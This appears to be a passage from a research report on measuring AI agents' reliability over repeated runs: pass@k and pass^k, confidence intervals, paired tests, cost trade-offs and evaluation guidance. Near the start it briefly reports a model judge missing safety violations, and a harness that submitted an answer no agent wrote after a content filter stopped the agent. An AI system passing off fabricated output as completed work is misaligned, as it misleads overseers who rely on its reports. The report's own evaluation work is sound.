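- How often the grader accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, gave a language-model judge full transcripts of agents' work, and it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combined system of fixed rules and model judgements had found.
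- How crashed runs count. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 58 failed runs of one agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent and the surrounding software had then submitted an answer that no agent wrote.
- The total cost, including failed attempts and the selector.
- The number of successes and attempts for every task.

The counts per task are the most useful item to report, because others can use them to calculate the average, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n. The free software that accompanies *Don't Pass@k* (2025) computes all of these from one table of results. The counts also show whether a system is steady or erratic. NIST, the US standards agency, found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems,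 the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their success varied more between questions.

### Uncertainty about new tasks

Suppose a system succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. If each attempt was at a different task drawn from a large pool, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Suppose instead that the system made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, always solving six of the tasks and never solving the other four. The margin for new tasks is then at least 30 points, because the later attempts at each task only repeated the first result.

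The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. With enough attempts per question, the margin for benchmark accuracy shrinks almost to zero. For generalized accuracy, more attempts cannot shrink the margin below a limit set by the number of questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

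To calculate a 95% interval for new tasks, the evaluator can resample the benchmark's tasks. Each repetition draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each task together, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. If some tasks are variants of one another, the evaluator should draw whole families of tasks.

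Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, resampled runs instead. They ran each coding agent five times on the benchmark's 101 bugs in Microsoft business software. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, fixed 68.5% of the bugs on average, with an interval from 65.7% to 71.3%. They explain that this interval covers only variation between runs on the same bugs. The agent fixed 49.5% of the bugs in all five runs, so its success rate must have varied widely from bug to bug. The margin for new bugs would be at least 6 points either way, more than twice the published margin.

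### Comparing two systems

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Much of the uncertainty about each system's score comes from how hard the tasks are, and this partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To get an interval for the difference, the evaluator resamples the tasks as before and recalculates both scores from the same draw.

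To test significance, Sun and Hansen took the difference in successes between two systems on each bug. If neither system is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so they worked out how often random signs would produce a total as large as the observed one. Claude Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor by 65.1% to 59.8% in the GitHub Copilot program, with a p-value of 0.026. Opus 4.6 scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code than in Copilot, but with a p-value of 0.075. On pass^5, Copilot was ahead instead, by 50.5% to 49.5%, but this is a difference of a single bug and no evidence that either program is more consistent.

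A report should include a separate paired test of consistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted the tasks that an agent solved on every run only after a change, then subtracted those it solved on every run only before the change. Clearer instructions produced a net gain of 48 tasks for their GPT-5 agent. This count shows changes on individual tasks that can cancel out in the overall pass^k.

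### More tasks or more attempts

With n attempts at each of M tasks, the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for new tasks, is

v/M + w/(Mn),

where v is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness within tasks. More tasks reduce both terms, but more attempts reduce only the second. If extra tasks cost nothing to prepare, the best way to estimate the average is to attempt many tasks once each.

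If preparing a task costs as much as a attempts, the best number of attempts per task is

n = √(aw/v).

Suppose a is 8 and the average success rate is 60%. The best n is then 2 for a fairly steady system (v = 0.16, w = 0.08) and about 9 for an erratic one (v = 0.02, w = 0.22).

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a limited number of model calls on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. A planned allocation covered every question first, then used the remaining calls on differently worded prompts. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large with the same number of calls. When more calls were available, the planned allocation's error was half that of asking each question once with a single prompt.

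Repeated attempts are still necessary for unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k, which need at least k attempts per task, and for comparing systems whose scores are close, since a small difference on a fixed benchmark can easily be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, which is within the range they found, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Averages of five runs each would differ that much only about 0.2% of the time.

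*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of such a lead disappearing. One configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, partly because it scored 0.300 higher on one task. After repeated runs, the lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

Five runs may be enough to compare agents but too few to score one precisely. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) examines agents on four tasks. In 42% of the pairs of agent configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Five runs were enough on average to tell configurations apart, but the interval for any one configuration's score on a task remained wide.

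An evaluator can also repeat only some of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan for five runs of each of 880 coding tasks, with a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. They estimate the score from the first runs, and use the number of tasks on which the two runs disagree to estimate how far the missing runs could change it. Across 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals than choosing 1,100 runs at random in 15 cases, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The method requires choosing the repeated tasks before seeing any results. The intervals are for the score that all 4,400 runs would have given, so they do not include uncertainty about new tasks.

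### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. Before seeing any results, they treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each question. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for that question is

(c + 1)/(n + 2),

and the model's score is the average over all questions. Three successes in three attempts give 80% instead of 100%. The main advantage is the interval. When all attempts at every question agree, the usual formula for variation between attempts gives a margin of zero, while the Bayesian interval allows for the possibility that further attempts would turn out differently.

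The Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as the plain average when they have the same number of attempts. Any gain in ranking therefore comes from using the average instead of pass@k. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs each score needed to settle on the final ranking. On two of the competitions, the Bayesian score needed about 44 and 27 runs on average, compared with 70 and 49 for pass@k. On the other two, pass@k often failed to reach the final ranking.

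But the final ranking was the ranking by average success over all 80 runs, so the test shows only that the average finds that ranking more quickly than pass@k does. It does not show that pass@k is a poor measure of whether one of k attempts will succeed, since the correct order of models on that question may be different.

Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, so following the rule would produce a false winner less than 1% of the time. Their formula for the difference between the two scores is a better guide. Both methods treat the questions as fixed, so neither gives the uncertainty for new questions.

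### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding agents for a service that makes three attempts at each job and delivers one. The evaluators run each agent 12 times on each of five tasks. They divide each agent's attempts at a task into four groups of three, in the order they ran, and let the selector pick one attempt from each group.

| Task | A: successes in 12 | B: successes in 12 | A: correct picks in 4 | B: correct picks in 4 |
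|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The table below uses the unbiased estimates of pass^3 and pass@3, averaged over the five tasks. An attempt costs $0.50 with A and $0.40 with B.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Pass^3 | 55% | 16% |
| Pass@3 | 65% | 91% |
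| Delivered performance, three attempts | 60% | 70% |
| Cost per correct result, one attempt | $0.83 | $0.73 |
| Cost per correct result, three attempts | $2.50 | $1.71 |

A is ahead on a single attempt and far ahead if the same job must succeed three times in a row. B is ahead if the system can try three times and choose. The selector adds 15 points to B's average success rate but nothing to A's, because A's attempts at a task nearly always agree and leave little to choose between. A report could accompany the two tables with this text:

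> The evaluators fixed k = 3 before the first run because the service will make three attempts. Both agents ran at temperature 1 with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. The selector runs the tests supplied with each task and picks the attempt that passes the most, breaking ties at random. It has no access to the hidden tests that determine the grade. A programmer checked 20 grades and found one wrong program that had passed the hidden tests. Two of B's attempts crashed and count as failures. The 120 attempts cost $54, and running the tests cost almost nothing. B leads by 10 points on delivered performance, the main measure. The 95% interval for B's lead on new tasks runs from −42 to +62 points, so this evaluation cannot show which agent is better for the service.

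This interval is calculated from the differences on the five tasks using the t distribution, because resampling so few tasks would give an interval that is too narrow. A's 5-point lead on a single attempt is just as uncertain. Its margin for new tasks is 49 points either way, because A does better on three tasks and much worse on two. Treating all 120 attempts as independent would give a margin of 18 points, which is far too small for new tasks and too large for these five tasks alone, where the margin is about 13 points. To find out which agent is better, the company needs to add tasks rather than run more attempts at these five.

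### Current practice and official guidance

Published results often fall well short of this. Bjarnason and colleagues say that research papers, model releases and leaderboards standardly use a single run per task. Papers often call the result pass@1 without giving the number of runs. Some developers do repeat their tests. Anthropic, for example, did so for its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, but mostly published averages and totals.

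Newer tests of agents are more informative. Ye and colleagues run every task three times and report the average score, pass@3 and pass^3. On 199 of their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one more task than Claude Opus 4.6 in at least one of the three runs (a pass@3 of 82.9% against 82.4%), but far fewer in all three (a pass^3 of 57.8% against 70.4%). Sun and Hansen report the average and pass^5 but leave out pass@k, because they think software engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds. That is sensible for their use, and publishing how many runs succeeded on each bug would let people with other uses calculate the metrics they need.

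Evaluations also differ in how they treat failed runs. Sun and Hansen repeat any run that ends without a submission, including runs in which the agent never finished. Li and colleagues count technical errors in their office tasks as failures. Repeating the runs gives a better estimate of how good the submitted fixes are, while counting them as failures is closer to what a customer experiences.

Official guidance covers much of the disclosure list but leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. The draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also advises evaluators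 to consider publishing results for individual questions. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to include the variation between runs in the published results. They had run 14 models five times per task and found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

The most specific advice is in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network recommends several trials per question, confidence intervals, full logs and checks of model judges against human judgements. It also warns that pass@k, a majority vote and the average over trials measure different things, so evaluators should choose the one that fits their purpose and document that choice. *Best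 Practice* does not cover agents in depth, although agents' repeated runs differ most in cost and consequences.

### Cost, single scores and old results

The strongest objection to repeated runs is their cost. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used more than 25 billion tokens, which few research groups could afford. But most claims need far fewer runs. On 500 tasks, one run is enough to establish a 30-point lead, though not a 2-point lead. Cheng and colleagues' design adds only 25% to the cost of running every task once. An evaluator who cannot afford the extra runs can still publish a single-run score with an interval that reflects its uncertainty, and avoid claiming a small lead.

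For readers who want one number, evaluators can choose a main measure before the test and report it first. This is better than combining several measures into a single score. For example, averaging pass@2 and pass^2 only gives the average success rate again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum standards instead. Under its draft scheme, an agent that fails a safety minimum cannot receive a reliability profile, however high its average performance.

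Some old results remain useful after the main measure changes. A single-run score and the average of ten runs estimate the same quantity, so they are comparable if the tasks and settings are the same, though the single-run score is noisier. Evaluators should therefore include the average success rate in every report, even when it is not the main measure. Old pass@k scores are harder to reuse, because converting a pass@10 into a pass@5 requires the success counts for each task. If the developer never published those counts and has withdrawn the model, the comparison is no longer possible.
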